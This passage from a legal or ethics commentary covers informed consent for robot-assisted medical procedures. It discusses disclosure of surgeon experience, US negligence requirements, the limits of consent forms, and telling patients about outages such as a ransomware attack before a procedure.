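Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that doctors may be negligent if they conceal the risks of using the robot or their level of skill with it. American courts disagree about whether surgeons must disclose their experience without being asked, but a patient in Taylor's position would have had good reason to ask. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also say that doctors can be liable for failing to obtain proper consent even if the patient suffers no harm. In the United States, however, a patient suing for negligence over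 missing information must usually show an injury that they would have avoided by refusing the procedure.

The explanation given to a patient should suit the procedure. Before a robotic blood draw, it may be enough to say that the machine will choose the vein and insert the needle, that a phlebotomist is nearby, and that a manual draw is available. Before surgery, the patient should also know how often the team has to finish without the robot and whether someone present can do that.

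A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks the surgeon has explained. The form does not normally excuse careless treatment or a defective robot, and a hospital should not use it to transfer the risk of either to the patient.

Consent also depends on conditions on the day of the procedure. Kidd alleged that nobody told her about the ransomware attack before she gave birth, so she had no chance to choose another hospital. If an outage has disabled a robot's monitoring or its backup, staff should tell the patient beforehand and offer to postpone the procedure if waiting is safe.
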